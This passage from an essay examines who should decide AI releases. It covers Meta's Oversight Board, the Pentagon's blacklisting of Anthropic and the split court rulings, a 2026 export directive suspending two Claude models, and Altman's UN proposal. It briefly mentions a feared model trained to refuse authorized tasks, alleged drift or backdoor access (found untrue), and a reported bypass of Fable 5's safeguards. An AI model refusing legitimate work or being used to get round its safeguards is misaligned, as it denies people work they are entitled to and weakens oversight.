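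Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff, and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Members therefore have much better protection than Tarn's committee. But Meta chose the first trustees and helped choose the first members, and the trust will eventually run short if the company stops adding to it.

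Under the charter, the board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta also applies the ruling to identical posts in similar contexts where it considers this feasible. The board's recommendations about Meta's general rules are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

A 2023 case involved both kinds of decision. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a video, and Meta had left it up. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

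Meta cannot weaken the Oversight Board's charter alone, because an amendment also needs the agreement of the board and the trustees. The charter is therefore better protected than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But Meta still writes the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but the board had no power to reverse them.

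If Tarn had a similar board, the members could rule that the model failed the 99% standard, and Tarn would have to withhold it. But Tarn could then lower the standard to 90% and submit the model again. To prevent this, the charter would have to give the board a vote on any change that weakened the policy.

A body like Meta's Oversight Board would in one respect suit an AI developer better than it suits Meta, because a developer makes so few major releases that the board could review every one. The Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and decided 20 cases. But Meta loses almost nothing when it deletes a video, and there is little evidence that a company would obey a board it created if a ruling cost it $500 million.

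The board also depends on Meta for information and, unlike a court, cannot order the company to provide it. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Meta 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude in 2024. Most of the facts of the later dispute come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

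In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

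After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense, and made the designation formal on March 3. Congress created this power in 2010 to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

The government's case is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a supplier, are responsible for the country's defense. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in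 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. A Pentagon official told the court that Anthropic had proposed that the military phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. If that is accurate, having to call would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation.

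Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. A use can therefore be lawful and still be unsafe. Amodei also accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The second point narrows the disagreement considerably. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The courts have had to decide whether it could also label the company a security risk.

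### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Statute behind the designation | The 2010 procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
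| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The court also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The day after the government designated it one, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation emailed Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that the official thought Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage.

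The appeals court in Washington gave the military more latitude. In April, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, and refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the main reason for the September ruling, which was that the Department of War "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized.

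The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military is running it. That is a good answer to the fear of a hidden switch, but Anthropic also trains the next model and could train it to refuse more. The military tests each new model before using it, though tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. That risk seems a good reason to prefer another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to use a power that Congress designed to guard against sabotage.

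Together, the rulings seem to bar Anthropic from Defense Department work but leave it free to do other business with military contractors and civilian agencies. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

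In this case, Anthropic risked punishment for keeping a safety commitment, whereas with most such commitments a company risks punishment for breaking them. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It kept the two restrictions anyway, although it could have dropped them without anyone's consent. This shows that a company can sometimes keep a non-binding commitment even when doing so could be very expensive.

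The restrictions still covered only Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February 27 orders. Anthropic had no say in the deal's safety measures, which Amodei described to staff as "safety theater". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

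### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models the company considered safe enough to release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

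Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern. It understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other companies' models could find them too, and that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to everyone.

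This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong commercial interest in calling the problem minor. Officials may have had classified information they could not share. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

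No developer's safety committee is known to have withdrawn a public model this quickly. But export controls are a poor tool for the purpose. If the safeguards on Fable 5 were too weak, American criminals could exploit them as easily as foreign ones, yet the directive did not mention Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

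Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The FDA's procedure comes fairly close to this. If the FDA had handled Fable 5 like a new drug, Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have sought a hearing and gone to court. It would also have had to wait for approval before launching.

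### Who should have the last word?

The best argument for leaving release decisions to companies is that they understand their models. Officials who misunderstand a system may ban something harmless or miss something dangerous. The Pentagon, for example, warned in its written case against Anthropic that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, and that the company might have backdoor access. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic has no such access, and the government largely abandoned the point in court.

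Companies can also act within hours of a bad test result, while legislators take years. Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI when OpenAI released Astra.

Knowing the most about a product does not entitle a company to decide whether other people should bear its risks. Drug companies know their drugs better than the FDA does and run the trials themselves, but the FDA checks the results and decides whether to approve the drugs. A state could divide the work on AI similarly, with developers doing most of the testing and an agency setting the minimum standard. The agency would need enough experts to notice a misleading test, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

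States also have a better claim to decide for the public. Nobody outside the companies elected OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees. Voters can remove a president or a legislature, though they vote on many subjects at once and seldom choose a candidate because of one model.

Governments can also act quickly. The export directive took effect in an evening because it needed no new law, hearing or vote. Officials tend to act fastest when they use powers with the fewest checks, so a government that wants to be both quick and fair has to set up its procedure before an emergency.

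The government has a conflict of interest too, because it buys AI for the military and wants its own country's developers to stay ahead. A government that depends on a model may be reluctant to find it unsafe, and one that wants fewer restrictions may call a cautious developer disloyal.

### Altman's proposal to the Security Council

A state's authority also has geographic limits. The United States can bind developers on its territory, but a Chinese developer can train a model without US permission. A government may therefore worry that slowing its own companies would let other countries get ahead, much as companies argue that pausing alone would let competitors get ahead.

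On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman raised this problem at the United Nations Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called for common national and international standards for testing what models can do, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify that others were complying. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

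Altman said in a speech that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control. The speech did not change his power to approve OpenAI's releases.

Shared standards would help even if nobody could enforce them, because governments and customers could more easily see which developers fell short. But the standards may be easier for large developers to meet than for small ones. Altman acknowledged this risk, saying that the standards should not protect established companies and should work for open models too.

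Enforcement would be much harder. The Security Council can impose obligations on countries, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, China and the United States, are home to most of the leading developers. An agreement would probably have to depend on each government believing that the others were complying. Verification is therefore the most important part of the proposal, though it has the least detail so far.

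### What limits the state?

The five questions about a company's commitments can also be asked about a government's decision. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth decided on the designation and the president could have dismissed him, but neither could rewrite the statute. In it, Congress required the secretary to consult other officials, conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Lin found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

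Outsiders can follow the Pentagon's March 3 decision to blacklist Anthropic almost day by day because the company sued. The Pentagon disclosed the documents behind the decision only after Anthropic had filed its case, and Lin's order quotes internal memos, private emails and the agencies' instructions to their staff. Outsiders cannot follow OpenAI's decision to release Astra in the same way, because no law gives them access to what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

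Courts are also an imperfect limit, because judges defer to the military, particularly in wartime, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who can afford it and is willing to anger a major customer. Anthropic had billions of dollars and other buyers, but a small contractor given the same three-day ultimatum would probably have signed.

The rehearing therefore matters to other companies. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials told the court that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). If the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the military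 will have to consider that a restriction it adopts for safety could later count as evidence that it cannot be trusted.
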